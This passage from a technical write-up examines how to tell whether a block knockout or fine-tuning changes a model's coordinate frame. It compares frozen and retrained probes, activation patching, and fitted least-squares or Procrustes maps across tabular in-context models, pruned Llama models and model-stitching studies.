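Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were the opposite case. Probes at the last token identified the true statements perfectly in every base model, but the OLMo 2 base model answered poorly ($d' = 0.80$) and the Apertus base model ranked false statements above true ones ($d' = -0.88$). Fine-tuning raised $d'$ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to the maximum, 4.54, for Apertus, while the probes stayed perfect.

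In OLMo 2, patching showed that fine-tuning changed how the model represents the statement, although the probe scores suggest that only the readout changed. Laubrock replaced the base model's activations for the statement alone, after block 12, with the fine-tuned model's, and this transferred 82% of the improvement. The later blocks were still the base model's, so they could already use a well-represented negation. In Apertus, the same replacement transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement came from the tokens after the statement.

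These exchanges test how the model's own blocks read their input, which neither probe does. At a given depth, they show where the checkpoints differ, but not what in the training caused the difference.

### Changing only the training data

Laubrock therefore fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on several versions of the same data. One version contained only 20,000 ordinary conversations. Others also included 1,994 authorship judgments of news texts, with either correct or random labels. The scores below are for the separate set of newspaper segments. The last column shows how much the transferred probe's $d'$ drops at the last token, in the upper third of the network.

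| Added judgments | Answers' $d'$ | Transferred probe's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.86 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 2.09 |

Training on random labels made the transferred probe considerably worse but didn't change how well the model's answers separated the two classes. So even in a working model with a trained reader, how badly a transferred probe fails is a poor measure of how much the model's judgments have changed. Newly fitted probes scored between 2.93 and 3.14 after each kind of training, close to the base model's 3.14.

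Training on correct labels also made the answers worse on the chats, with a $d'$ of −0.58, compared with 0.04 without the added judgments. A probe for AI authorship fitted to news in the base model had the wrong sign on the chats too, and its scores correlated with the fine-tuned models' answers (rank correlation 0.68). Training apparently taught the model to use a signal it already represented, even on texts where that signal was misleading.

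The runs differed only in the added judgments, so the experiment identifies a cause, which comparing released checkpoints can't do. But it doesn't explain why the released version of OLMo 2 scored −0.54 on the newspaper segments. Its developers fine-tuned all its weights on about 940,000 conversations, and Laubrock's smaller run on ordinary conversations didn't reproduce the decline.

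## Testing the frame directly with a fitted map

If a knockout only moves class information into different coordinates, a simple transformation should be able to move it back, and the unchanged later blocks should then work about as well as before. Running those blocks on the transformed activations tests this directly, without inferring from a frozen probe's failure that the network can't use its input.

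The case that most needs such a test is TabICLv2 without the last block of its column embedder, where a retrained probe succeeds but the model fails. The test would have four steps:

1. Run the intact and the altered model on the same tables, and save the vectors that enter the first in-context block in each.
2. On some of the tables, fit a map from the altered vectors to the intact ones.
3. On the other tables, apply the map to the altered vectors and let the unchanged in-context blocks and output stage continue from the result.
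4. Compare the accuracy with 0.583, the altered model's score, and 0.864, the intact model's.

### Why copying in the clean activations proves little

It would be easier to skip the fitting and copy in the intact vectors themselves. Biloš and colleagues used activation patching in this way on ten datasets. They knocked out a block or shuffled the context labels, patched one site with activations from a clean run, and computed

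$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{corrupt}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

Recovery was 1.000 in 12 of the 13 combinations of site and corruption. In TabPFNv2 without block 0, for example, patching at block 0, 5 or 9 restored exactly the intact model's accuracy.

These results follow from the method. Let $h$ be the intact model's state at the patched site and $G$ the computation after it. The patch overwrites the entire state with $h$, so the intact and patched runs both output $G(h)$. The recovery would be 1 even if the knockout had set every activation to zero. In three of the 12 combinations, there was also nothing to recover, since the corrupted model scored 0.892 and the intact one 0.891. The single exception, with a recovery of 0.043, occurred where shuffled labels could re-enter the model after the patch.

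A fitted map doesn't have this problem, because for rows not used to fit it, the later blocks receive only what the map can compute from the altered vector.

### Two ways to fit the map

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the altered vectors and the rows of $Y$ the intact vectors for the same inputs, after subtracting the column means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. The map has the form

$$g(\tilde h) = (\tilde h - \bar x)\,T + \bar y.$$

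The means take care of any offset, which leaves the matrix $T$. Least squares chooses the $T$ that minimises $\lVert XT - Y \rVert^2$:

$$T_{\text{LS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

This amounts to a separate linear regression for each intact coordinate. When there are few rows, researchers usually add a penalty $\alpha I$ to $X^\top X$, which gives ridge regression.

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, so $T^\top T = I$. Expanding the error gives

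$$\lVert XT - Y \rVert^2 = \lVert X \rVert^2 + \lVert Y \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(T^\top X^\top Y).$$

Only the last term depends on $T$. If $X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the best choice is

$$T_{\text{rot}} = U V^\top.$$

Multiplying this by $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\lVert X \rVert^2$ also corrects a change in overall scale.

A rotation leaves the dot product between any two vectors unchanged. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves an approximate converse: if two models give nearly the same dot products, some orthogonal map aligns them closely. A researcher can therefore compare the dot products before and after the knockout without fitting a map. If they differ greatly, no rotation will closely align the new vectors with the originals.

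In the earlier two-coordinate example, the intact activations were $(2y, n)$. After the swap to $(n, 2y)$, averaging the products of altered and intact coordinates gives

$$\frac{1}{N}X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{rot}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the map swaps the coordinates back. After erasure, which leaves $(0, n)$, the best linear map returns $(0, n)$. It returns the same vector for the nonlinear code $(yn, n)$, because neither $yn$ nor $n$ correlates with $y$. A failed linear map is therefore as ambiguous as a failed retrained probe.

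### When the map does the missing block's work

A successful map shows that the altered vectors contained the information the later blocks needed, since no function of those vectors can add information about the label. But the map may have had to compute the needed quantity from that information.

Suppose a block receives $(a, b, 0)$ and writes the sum of the first two coordinates into the third, giving $(a, b, a+b)$. Skipping the block leaves $(a, b, 0)$. Least squares finds a map that does the same addition, so the later blocks work perfectly. But the map computes the sum itself rather than recovering it from a different frame.

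Allowing only rotations makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. If $a$ and $b$ are independent with equal variance, the best rotation turns $(a, b, 0)$ into approximately

$$(0.79a - 0.21b,\ \ 0.79b - 0.21a,\ \ 0.58(a+b)).$$

A later block that uses only the sign of the third coordinate would recover completely, although the other two coordinates are now slightly wrong.

The problem is most direct when the researcher skips a whole block and fits the map right after it. The altered vectors are then the block's input and the intact vectors are its output, so the fitted map is a linear approximation of the block. If a rotation is enough, the block mainly rotates the stream, which is a reasonable meaning for "sets up a coordinate frame". If only a general linear map works, the block may be combining features.

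Recovery may also be common. Cannistraci and Vogt successfully replaced most blocks of tabular models with a linear map, which suggests that many blocks would pass a general linear test, including blocks that nobody claims set up a frame.

### Restrictions and controls

Fitting several maps, from the most restricted to the most flexible, helps identify what the knockout changed. The table gives the number of fitted values at TabICLv2's width of 512.

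| Map | What it can correct | Fitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Added constant | Offset | 512 |
| Constant and one factor per coordinate | Offset and scale | 1,024 |
| Constant and rotation | Offset and direction | 131,328 |
| Constant and any linear map | All of these, and it can form new combinations | 262,656 |

Right after a skipped block, adding only the constant is the same as substituting the block's mean output.

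The researcher can also let the map add only a correction to the vectors, restrict the correction's rank to $r$ directions, and increase $r$ until accuracy recovers. A small $r$ limits how much of the missing computation the map can supply, but it isn't a complete safeguard here because the benchmark's tables have at most ten classes, so ten directions are enough to write the whole answer.

A map fitted without labels can't learn the answers directly, but it may learn them from the intact activations it is fitted to. In TabPFNv2, for instance, a linear probe can decode the class from the activations after block 9, so a map fitted to those activations partly learns to copy the intact model's predictions.

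With in-context models, a good safeguard is to fit the map on some tables and test it on others. A rule for recognising classes of wine, learned from one table, won't help with loans, whereas the in-context blocks have the same weights for every table and so need the same frame. Pooling tables also provides enough data. Iris has only 150 rows, far too few to fit a map with 512 inputs, but the 49 tables together have about 51,500. The map should be fitted on query rows, so that it can't use the labels attached to context rows.

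Several comparison maps would help to interpret a recovery:

- A map fitted to shuffled pairs, where each altered vector has the intact vector of a different row as its target. If this also restores accuracy, the later blocks needed vectors with typical averages and spread, and the map didn't have to recover anything about individual rows.
- A map fitted to the removal of another block. If a map for column block 0 also repairs the removal of column block 2, it is correcting something general, such as scale.
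- A map fitted to an earlier point in the network. In TabPFNv2, researchers could map the vectors that enter the stack to the intact vectors after block 9. If this works as well as a map from the altered vectors after block 9, then the recovery is no evidence that the altered run preserved any of the model's own class structure.

### Realigning activations so that old probes work

Duan used fitted maps to repair probes after model updates. For each model, update and layer, Duan ran the original and updated models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map from the updated model's activations to the original model's. Duan then applied the original probe to mapped activations from other prompts.

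Of 216 combinations of probe, model, update and layer, 105 did not need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111, including 51 of the 54 combinations for a probe that detects personal data. Updates had lowered that probe's AUROC from 0.855 by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes much worse. Duan concludes that the updates had moved the signal without erasing it.

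The definition of "repaired" is generous because a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. For example, a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The figures for personal data are far better than this minimum, so the generous definition doesn't explain the result.

But the repaired probe is still only a linear probe. If the map is $Ah + c$, then

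$$W(Ah + c) + b = (WA)h + (Wc + b),$$

which is a linear classifier on the updated activations. It can't outperform the best such classifier, and Duan's retrained probes had already recovered most of the loss. The new evidence is that one map, fitted without labels, served four different probes at a layer. A shared change of coordinates would explain this better than four unrelated changes. Duan didn't run the later blocks on the mapped activations.

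*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) also uses probes as the readers, after mapping activations between 42 ordered pairs of language models. In one version of the test, it chooses among the receiving model's probes by how well each one reads the mapped activations. This makes the map look somewhat better, so a test of the frame should fix its probe beforehand.

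Shire and Kim found that realignment can preserve a probe's ranking of prompts but still change which ones it flags. Because Duan does not state how the maps were fitted, they tried both ridge regression and Procrustes. The share of harmless prompts flagged missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with the ridge map and in 13 with Procrustes.

One likely reason for the difference is that regression predictions are less spread out than the real values. For example, if a probe flags the top 1% of normally distributed scores on harmless prompts, it flags less than 0.5% when the mapped activations reproduce only 80% of the variance in those scores. A rotation preserves the length of every centred vector and so avoids much of this shrinkage. The same shrinkage could harm later blocks, so a ridge map might fail to restore a model's accuracy even if only the frame changed.

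### Linear maps in place of language-model blocks

Researchers who compress language models have run the other half of the test, in which the remaining blocks process the mapped activations. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025) removed a quarter of the blocks from Llama 3 8B Instruct and fitted a linear map to make up for them. The map acts on the output of the last MLP before the gap, so they could merge it into that MLP's weights.

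The table compares kinds of map. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the correct next word a higher probability. Accuracy is an average over several benchmarks, shown as a percentage of the intact model's.

| Map | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.11 | 100 |
| No map | 2,216.96 | 82.5 |
| Rotation | 700.57 | 85.7 |
| One factor per coordinate | 89.09 | 88.4 |
| Any linear map | 21.21 | 89.6 |

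The general map recovered about 40% of the lost accuracy, and scaling alone recovered about a third. Scaling did much better than rotation even though it has only 4,096 fitted values, about 2,000 times fewer than rotation. Shopkhoev and colleagues conclude that scaling matters more than rotation. But the rotation was at a disadvantage because it acted only on the output of one MLP and couldn't lengthen that output to replace what eight blocks add.

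The results also depended on the text used for fitting. A least-squares map fitted to ordinary web pages improved perplexity to 26.74, but its benchmark accuracy was 80.5%, worse than using no map. On a science quiz, a map fitted to the quiz's own training questions scored 0.89, compared with 0.858 for one fitted to general instructions. A pure change of coordinates would be the same for all texts, so the maps were probably approximating, at least in part, what the blocks do with a particular kind of text.

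Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, used a map that has much less room to compute anything new. They removed 9 of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 blocks and multiplied each coordinate by

$$d_k = \frac{\text{mean size of coordinate } k \text{ after the removed blocks}}{\text{mean size of coordinate } k \text{ before them}}.$$

These factors depend only on averages, and they can't combine coordinates. They lowered the average perplexity from 56.10 to 33.70, about halfway to the intact model's 11.65, but recovered only about a sixth of the lost accuracy on question answering. The complete patch also rotates the vectors before scaling and rotates them back after, because a few tokens have extremely large values in some coordinates. This lowered perplexity further, to 30.29.

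So part of the damage from removing blocks comes from a change of scale. Scale matters even though each block normalises its input, because the block adds its output to the unnormalised stream. If the stream is too small, the block's contribution is too large in proportion.

This is only indirect evidence about frames in tabular models. Both studies removed several blocks at once and chose blocks that changed the stream little, while the disputed cases in tabular models involve the one block whose removal does the most damage. Shopkhoev and colleagues came closest to a single-block test when they replaced eight blocks with a separate map for each. Llama's accuracy was then 0.609, compared with 0.624 when one map replaced eight consecutive blocks and 0.697 for the intact model.

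### Why recovery after fine-tuning is weaker evidence

People who remove blocks to make a model smaller usually train it again afterwards, a step they call healing. Shopkhoev and colleagues compared this with training only the map, in Llama 2 7B with a quarter of its blocks missing:

| What they trained after fitting the map | Trained weights | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model, for comparison | – | 3.40 | 0.675 |
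| Nothing | 0 | 22.36 | 0.613 |
| The map | 16.8 million | 5.40 | 0.644 |
| The whole model | 6.3 billion | 4.91 | 0.647 |

Training the whole model lets the later blocks adapt to a new frame, but it also lets them learn to do the missing block's work. Either would restore performance, so recovery doesn't show which was needed. The model might recover even if the knockout had erased what the block computed, as long as the original input was still available.

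Training only the map keeps the later blocks fixed and achieves nearly the same accuracy. But the map now learns from the model's errors in predicting text instead of the difference between altered and intact activations. Its output may therefore improve the later blocks' predictions without resembling their usual input.

Model stitching has the same weakness. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (2015). They joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another with a small trainable layer, and found that the early layers of different networks were largely interchangeable. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched together networks trained with and without labels and lost little accuracy. Both studies trained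 the connecting layer on the task, so it could supply some of the computation. Laubrock exchanged blocks between checkpoints without a connecting layer, which avoids this problem but leaves any difference in coordinates uncorrected.

*Two Stages of Folding* (2026) uses a map fitted to activations to carry internal states from one protein-folding model to another, whose unchanged later blocks then continue from them. The map first removes correlations between coordinates and gives them equal variance, then applies a Procrustes rotation. Between ESMFold and OpenFold, it reached an $R^2$ of about 0.9.

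With shuffled pairs, the $R^2$ was close to −1, about the same as for a random rotation. A map whose output varies as much as the target but that has learned nothing about individual inputs should score about −1, because its squared error is twice the target's variance. Ordinary regression on shuffled pairs would predict the average and score about 0. However, both folding models were intact, so these maps connect two complete computations and don't have to make up for a missing block.

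### What the full test could settle in TabICLv2

None of these experiments combines a single-block knockout, frozen and retrained probes, and a fitted map whose output is fed into the model's unchanged later blocks. It isn't clear whether anyone has run that test.

The strongest support for a changed frame in TabICLv2 would be if a shift, rotation and rescaling fitted on some tables raised accuracy on other tables most of the way from 0.583 to 0.864. If only a general linear map worked, or if each table needed its own map, the removed block would more likely have been computing something that the map now supplies.

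The map might also restore the frozen probe's score but not the model's. The frozen probe scores 0.555 on the altered vectors, and the retrained probe's 0.752 suggests how far a linear map could raise that score. If the frozen probe rose to about 0.752 while the model stayed near 0.583, correcting the coordinates of the class information would not be enough to restore the model, and the in-context blocks would depend on something the probe doesn't measure.
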